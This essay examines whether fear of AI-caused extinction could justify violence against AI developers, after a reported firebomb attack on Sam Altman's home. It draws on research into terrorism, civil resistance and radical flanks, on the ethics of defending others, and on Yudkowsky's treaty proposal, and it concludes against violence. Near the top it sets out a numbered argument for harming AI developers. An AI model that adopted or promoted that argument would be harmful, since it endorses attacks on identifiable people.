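Most people who fear that AI will end humanity have never attacked anybody, and the main campaign groups forbid violence. Some of their opponents are puzzled that anyone who really believed a few companies were about to kill his children would stop at a petition. Days after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, the Institute for Family Studies' *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* (2026) called it "unsurprising" that people had responded to such warnings with violence.

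The argument that the attacker allegedly acted on, and that some critics think follows from the warnings, goes roughly like this:

1. If AI development continues, human extinction is likely.
2. Identifiable people are causing the danger.
3. Harming those people would make extinction less likely.
4. Peaceful means won't be enough.
5. It is permissible to harm people when this is necessary to prevent a much greater harm.
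6. So it is permissible to harm the people who develop AI.

An attacker would use this argument to defend violence, while a critic can use it to discredit the warnings, reasoning that a belief with such a terrible conclusion must be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack, calls the critic's reasoning "deranged". Whether a machine could kill everyone doesn't depend on what someone might do after hearing about it. But if the warnings are true, either at least one of the argument's other premises is false or the attacker was right.

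### How much depends on the probability

The chance of extinction by AI is very uncertain, and surveys of AI researchers only collect guesses about it. Someone who claims to have killed in defence of others normally has to show that the victim posed a real and immediate threat, and a survey of worried experts doesn't show that.

However, this objection gets weaker as the evidence of danger gets stronger, and it won't persuade anyone who is already certain. The number of lives at stake can also make the uncertainty seem unimportant. Suppose that an attack would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and a murderer could tell himself that he had done far more good than harm. But if the attack set back a treaty and raised the chance by the same amount, 8,000 more people would die on average. Estimates of such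 small changes are guesses, as they are for an ultimatum that threatens extinction, so an attacker would need some other reason to think that violence helps.

Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who fears that his child has cancer. No degree of certainty about the diagnosis would justify the parent in killing puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One commenter on the essay found this unfair, since the attacker presumably thought that Altman was part of the cause. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to a man who bombs nuclear power stations to put an end to cancer. That man at least has a theory of how his violence would help, and someone has to show him why the theory is wrong.

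### Whether an attack would slow AI down

Yudkowsky argues that violence wouldn't prevent extinction, because the AI industry can replace anyone it loses. He thinks that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the lab, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. Someone who stops a coal-fired power station can claim to have made the world slightly cooler, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, not save 5% of humanity.

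Developers defend their work by arguing that rivals would build the technology without them. Yudkowsky accepts that this is true of individual researchers, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". If an engineer's resignation would make no difference, neither would killing her. If one executive does have great influence over the industry, persuading him or passing a law that binds him would also help.

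Yudkowsky may exaggerate how replaceable everybody is. Some people probably are hard to replace, and a delay of a few months could matter if governments were close to an agreement. Another commenter imagined an attacker hoping to frighten others out of the industry, but that would take a long campaign against thousands of people in several countries. Companies would probably respond with more guards and more secrecy, and the secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check what they were building. The violence could also disrupt safety research, and governments negotiating a pause would have to avoid looking as if they had given in to it.

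### What violence has achieved

Attackers might instead hope to force a government to act. Abrahms (2006) examined whether the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 had achieved their 42 stated policy objectives. He counted partial successes as successes, and credited them to terrorism even when something else, such as a peace process, might have been responsible. The groups still achieved only three, or 7%. If limited progress also counts as success, the figure is 17%. He cites a study in which economic sanctions worked 34% of the time.

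All three successes came from groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka, though the government eventually defeated them. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives. The groups' aims also mattered, since three of eight demands for territory succeeded but all 22 attempts to transform or destroy a country failed.

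The sample probably makes terrorism look somewhat less effective than it is, because a group that won and disbanded before 2001 wouldn't be on the list. But *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) examined 125 violent campaigns and again found that attacks on civilians were significantly less effective. The study took account of the groups' strength and the scale of their aims, according to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research. Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) points out that whether terrorism is judged effective depends partly on whether a group must achieve all its goals or only win some concession.

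Abrahms studied organisations that had mostly been fighting for decades, so his percentages can't be used to predict what a lone attacker would achieve. His findings about targets and aims are more relevant. He counts attacks on businesses as attacks on civilians, and a worldwide halt to advanced AI is an even bigger demand than a revolution in one country. Both suggest that threats against the AI industry would fail. His figures don't cover sabotage that delays a project without winning any concession.

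*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded and 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth had at first expected the opposite, according to the Harvard Gazette (2019). In their 2011 book of the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan explain that nonviolent campaigns attract wide support from citizens, which helps to cut a regime off from the people and institutions it relies on.

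The gap may also exist partly because people turn to violence where peaceful protest was already hopeless. These campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory, while opponents of AI mostly want new laws, often in countries where they can vote, so neither percentage is an estimate of their chances. The explanation is more useful to them than the percentages, because a halt to AI would need the support of legislators, voters and probably some of the industry's engineers, and few of them would join a movement they associated with arson.

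Studies of protest are closer to the case of AI than studies of civil war. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the protest studies was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. Another commenter replied that few researchers would want to publish a paper in favour of violent protest, so the published studies may be biased.

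### What a violent fringe does for the moderates

Violence could also help a movement indirectly, by making its peaceful members look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, thought the attack on Altman's home might be having this effect. He said the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*.

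Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers described one, a moderate group, the same way to everybody and varied the aims and tactics of the other. In the climate experiment, this second group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

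Radical tactics made people less supportive of the group that used them, but slightly more supportive of the moderates. Average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

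The researchers also measured support for the causes themselves, such as by asking whether participants planned to eat less meat. They found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for either cause, but they didn't report any increase. So even if the effect applies to AI, an attack might win PauseAI some sympathy without increasing support for a pause.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They expect the effect to shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are really one. Some people tried this after the April attack. PauseAI complained in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that online commentators had called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". He is also accused of a much worse crime than throwing stones at cars.

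Governments might react differently from participants in an online experiment. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, studied nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, some of which had a terrorist fringe with the same goals. When there was fringe terrorism, campaigns with a hierarchy and central leadership were more likely to make substantial gains. Belgioioso and colleagues argue that a government that fears escalation has a reason to make a deal with moderates who can keep their supporters away from violence. In Thailand in 2006, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra called new elections after mass protests and a few terrorist attacks, and said he was worried about people who wanted to stir up violence.

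PauseAI can ban a stranger from its forum but has no authority over what he does next, so a government that made a deal with PauseAI would get little protection from violence in return. The study also gives moderates reasons not to welcome a violent fringe. Belgioioso and colleagues say that a campaign often loses legitimacy if it fails to condemn violence, and they cite earlier research that linked fringe violence to lower participation in peaceful campaigns.

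### Whether peaceful means have run out

By the summer of 2026, politicians were responding to public concern about AI. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that fourteen American states were considering moratoriums on data centres and that the House of Representatives had a new bipartisan bill on AI. The Trump administration had also moved towards regulation with an executive order. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington in the week of the attack for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

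A ban on data centres in one country wouldn't prevent extinction, because a superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky made this objection when asked about a proposed national ban. The people behind the proposal later added restrictions on chip exports, and he thinks it plausible that his objection influenced them. This one case suggests that politicians will listen to people who fear extinction, though it doesn't show that a treaty is close.

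Because lawmaking is slow, someone who expects a superintelligence within two years could reasonably doubt that laws will come in time, and the claim that peaceful means won't be enough becomes more plausible as the danger gets nearer. But violence would have to work within the same two years in every country with a serious AI industry, and nothing in the record of terrorism suggests that it could.

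Governments still have good reason to answer peaceful critics. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) describes 10,000 runs of a simulated society. A moderate movement prevailed when the authorities were responsive and protesters could dispute claims that they had failed. When the movement failed repeatedly and nobody could deny it, people gave up on it and became more willing to use radical methods. Real people may behave differently from simulated ones, and the model doesn't test whether radical methods work.

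### What the ethics of defending others requires

Most people who aren't pacifists think it can be right to use force, even deadly force, to protect others from an attacker. The usual conditions are that no less harmful method would work, that the force isn't out of proportion to the harm it prevents, and that it has a reasonable chance of success.

Proportionality is the easiest condition for someone who fears extinction to meet, since hardly any harm would look excessive beside the deaths of eight billion people. This makes the argument for violence feel stronger than it is, because violence must also be necessary and have a reasonable prospect of success. An attack isn't necessary while peaceful methods have a better chance of working, and it has no reasonable prospect of success if the company can replace the victim within weeks. Both objections hold even if extinction is very likely.

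Whether violence is justified also depends on whom the attacker harms. A man who is about to shoot into a crowd has given others a reason to use force against him. An engineer who writes software lawfully, and may believe it will save lives, has done nothing so direct. Any deaths her software led to would also depend on many other people's decisions. Even if the attacker still considers her guilty, he would have to explain why he may also endanger her family, since a firebomb can kill anyone in the house.

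Letting private individuals make this judgement creates another problem. Somebody else might believe, just as sincerely, that advanced AI will cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and that campaigners for a pause will be to blame for those deaths. He could use the same argument to justify attacking PauseAI. If a forecast is enough to justify killing, both attackers are justified, although at least one of them must be wrong.

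### Yudkowsky's treaty and the use of force

Yudkowsky wants governments to use force if nothing else works. In a March 2023 article in Time magazine, he called for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents have since claimed that he called for people to bomb data centres. He says that quotation is made up.

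Yudkowsky proposes that governments gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre, the others would first demand that the country shut it down. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He says the threat should be blunt because governments have started wars after misreading vague warnings.

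He distinguishes this from private violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run state, people can learn what the law forbids and stay safe by obeying it, but they can't predict what will provoke a stranger with a firebomb. The two also differ in practice, because a treaty could apply everywhere, while a lone attacker can reach only a few people. Shapira, who defended the proposal in a 2026 debate, added that any strictly enforced treaty allows for force as a last resort.

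A country that never signed the treaty is a harder case, because it has broken no promise and could fairly call an airstrike an act of war. Yudkowsky would accept the risk of war even with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He doesn't think it would use them in response, but if he is wrong, a huge number of people could die. Governments ought to meet the same conditions of necessity, proportion and likely success as anyone else, and an airstrike on such a country might fail all of them.

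One commenter also objected that state violence isn't always predictable, and that people outside the state sometimes have the better claim to be upholding the law, citing the English Parliament's war against Charles I. These are good reasons to worry about the treaty, but they don't make it a call for private violence. Someone can consistently support an airstrike by an alliance of governments and condemn a firebomb at Altman's gate.

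After the attack, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not want Altman to fear anything beyond the ordinary force of the law, "nor fire in the night". He also warned young readers about people who want faster AI development and had been taunting its opponents for not being violent. He took the taunts as a sign that violence would help the taunters' side. Some of them may only have meant to call their opponents insincere, but he is probably right that violence would help their side.

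### Who is responsible for what an attacker hears

Other opponents of advanced AI condemned the attack too. On the day it happened, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI condemned all violence and said its moderators had warned Moreno-Gama about his one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody firmly answered yes, and he stopped posting.

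In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place, because callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Goldman reports that Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him and his co-founder from the group in 2025.

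Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, thinks cases like these were predictable. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". Lubrano cautioned against blaming violence on the mere existence of such groups, and said that ignoring people's concerns can make them more extreme.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, also blamed the way people talk about AI, saying that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He criticised both "doomers", for their dark view of humanity, and people who promise that AI will give everyone a beachside home. He said the industry had to explain much better why AI would be good for people.

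Jason Wolfe, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. He thought the violence was terrible and that a few bad actors might have encouraged it, but he objected to lumping all critics together as doomers and suggesting that they shouldn't voice their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, which he thought made clear that people could have legitimate questions about AI.

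Gizmodo responded that AI executives had spread the frightening warnings themselves, partly to sell their products, and were now telling everyone else to calm down. Altman once told a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that OpenAI has also subpoenaed some of its critics, so its calls for more responsible criticism may look self-interested. Veilleux-Lepage's complaint about "AI evangelism", which The National reported, also puts some of the blame on executives.

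People who make these arguments often don't distinguish warning about a danger from justifying violence or inciting it. Justifying violence means claiming that it would be right, while inciting it means urging someone to commit it. The title of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a warning. Users on X who called the attack on Altman's home "justified" were justifying violence. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama was an incitement if, as reported, it called on others to kill executives.

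A warning can contribute to an attack without the speaker being to blame. If a doctor honestly reports an epidemic and a frightened man then burns down a laboratory, she isn't responsible for the fire. She would be partly to blame if she had exaggerated the danger or accused the laboratory without evidence. The same standard seems fair for people who warn about AI, whether they run campaigns or companies.

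People can supply parts of the argument for violence without meaning to. A campaigner who says it is almost too late, or an executive who says nobody can stop AI, gives listeners a reason to think peaceful means won't be enough. A critic who says that anybody who truly feared extinction would turn to violence may be telling a frightened person that he has to attack someone to prove he is sincere. Many cases are hard to judge from the words alone. Moreno-Gama's December 2025 post on PauseAI's forum, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," could have come from someone planning a peaceful march.

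Nobody has measured how much talk of extinction by AI increases the risk of violence. A huge number of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, but the critics can point to only a few who allegedly planned or threatened violence because of it. In Moreno-Gama's case, illness may have mattered more. If the danger is real, people have to talk about it to prevent it. Yudkowsky argues that no movement can prevent every disturbed person from acting in its name, and that it would be foolish to stop discussing a danger to everyone because one of them might.

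Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that peaceful campaigns matter more after the attack because they "give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but no one has tested it. Stop AI was right to forbid talk of violence on its forum, though the rule meant that when Moreno-Gama went quiet, nobody there knew what he was thinking. He allegedly threw the firebomb several months later.
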